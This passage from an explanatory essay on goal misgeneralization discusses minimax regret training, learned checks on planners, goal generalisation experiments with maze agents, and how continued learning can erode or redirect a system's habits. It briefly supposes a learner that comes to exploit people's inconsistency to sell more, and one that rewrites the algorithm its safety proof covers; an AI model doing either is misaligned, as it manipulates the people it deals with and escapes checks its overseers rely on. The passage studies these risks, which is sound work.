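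*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how low regret in training can hide a wrongly learned goal. A mouse gets 1 point for reaching the cheese in a maze. In 99 percent of the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average, so a training method that stops within 0.01 points of the best average score may produce such a mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in every later maze, it may get almost no points.

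They prove that a different training objective avoids this. An adversary chooses the mazes in which the learner's regret is highest, and training minimises that regret. For a mouse that ignores cheese, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner. If training brings the worst-case regret within 0.01 of the lowest possible, the learner's score is also within 0.01 of the best possible on any later mix of mazes. The guarantee covers only mazes the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes the reward is correct in all of them.

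In the experiments, ordinary training kept producing corner-seeking mice until about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner. Every version of adversarial training worked when only 1 percent did. The strongest adversary, which had the exact best score for each maze, worked at every share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. But adversaries usually have to estimate the best score. In a harder task with keys and chests, one adversary estimated it so badly that ordinary training did better.

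In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that unfamiliar situations are inevitable and that nobody can design or learn a "universally correct" reward function in advance. He therefore asks how a system could detect that it is uncertain. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* notes that a model that did well in training might act unsafely for reasons such as changed inputs, adversarial prompts and badly specified rewards. A learned check can help with some of these. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses planners that set themselves targets and have a second learned component to reject bad ones. The better this component judges which targets the agent can reach, the fewer mistaken targets the planner pursues. But because the component is learned, it can also fail in new settings.

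Newer experiments suggest that goals can stay fairly coherent in new settings even when nobody intended them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then learned to find a second object, but no training maze had more than one object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and scored every object based on which ones the agent reached first. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of pairs not used to fit them, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

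Shard theory gives a reason to expect consistency only between values that come up together, and these objects had never come up together. The agents may have carried their values over through features the objects shared with the old goal, such as colour and especially shape. An agent that likes objects according to how closely they resemble its old goal has a single ranking of them without ever having compared them. The result concerns a ranking of objects in small mazes, and doesn't show that the agents would treat lotteries consistently.

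### When the system keeps learning

A brain-like system goes on learning after its developers have tested it. Brown and Young found that the order of training affected what agents valued at the end. An agent that first learned to seek one object and then another still valued the first object's features to some extent, even those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage of training made the agent value that feature more, and it came to value the second object's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. The temporal-difference rule can have a similar effect, because once existing values predict the reward, the error is close to zero and the agent learns little more.

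The experiment involved tastes for objects, so it is only indirect evidence about a habit of correcting one's own intuitions. But the same mechanism suggests that the order in which habits are learned may matter. A learner that already gets full reward from the shortcut "accept if the win is bigger" has little reason to learn to calculate, while one that learned to calculate first might keep doing so for a while.

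Further learning strengthens a corrective habit if it keeps paying off, but can also wear it away. Take the learner that values calculating at 45 and refusing at 0, and suppose it now meets only bets to win $100 or lose $200. Each time, it spends 5 in effort and then refuses. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of calculating after *n* bets is

−5 + 50 × 0.9ⁿ

which falls below 0 after 22 bets. The learner then stops calculating, and if the good bets come back, it refuses them. With a learning rate of 0.01 the habit would last for 230 bets, but the learner would also take longer to recover it.

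Learning can also redirect the habit. Suppose the learner that describes every treatment both ways, by its survivors and by its deaths, goes to work for a supplier who rewards it for each order. The habit now helps it find the wording that sells best. The habit gets stronger, but the learner uses it to exploit other people's inconsistency instead of correcting its own.

Developers could stop the learning after testing, as Wang and colleagues did when they froze their networks' weights. The system's habits would then stay fixed, but so would any errors in its utility function, and a planner could keep exploiting them. Continued learning can correct such errors. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 comparisons to judge the planner's own behaviour, the drawer score under a hard search rose from 504 to 834. However, every correction also changes the system that the developers tested. A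 bound like Kosoy's has an advantage here because it covers the learner's whole lifetime, including its learning. But it would stop applying if the supplier changed what the learner is rewarded for, or if the learner rewrote the algorithm the proof covers.
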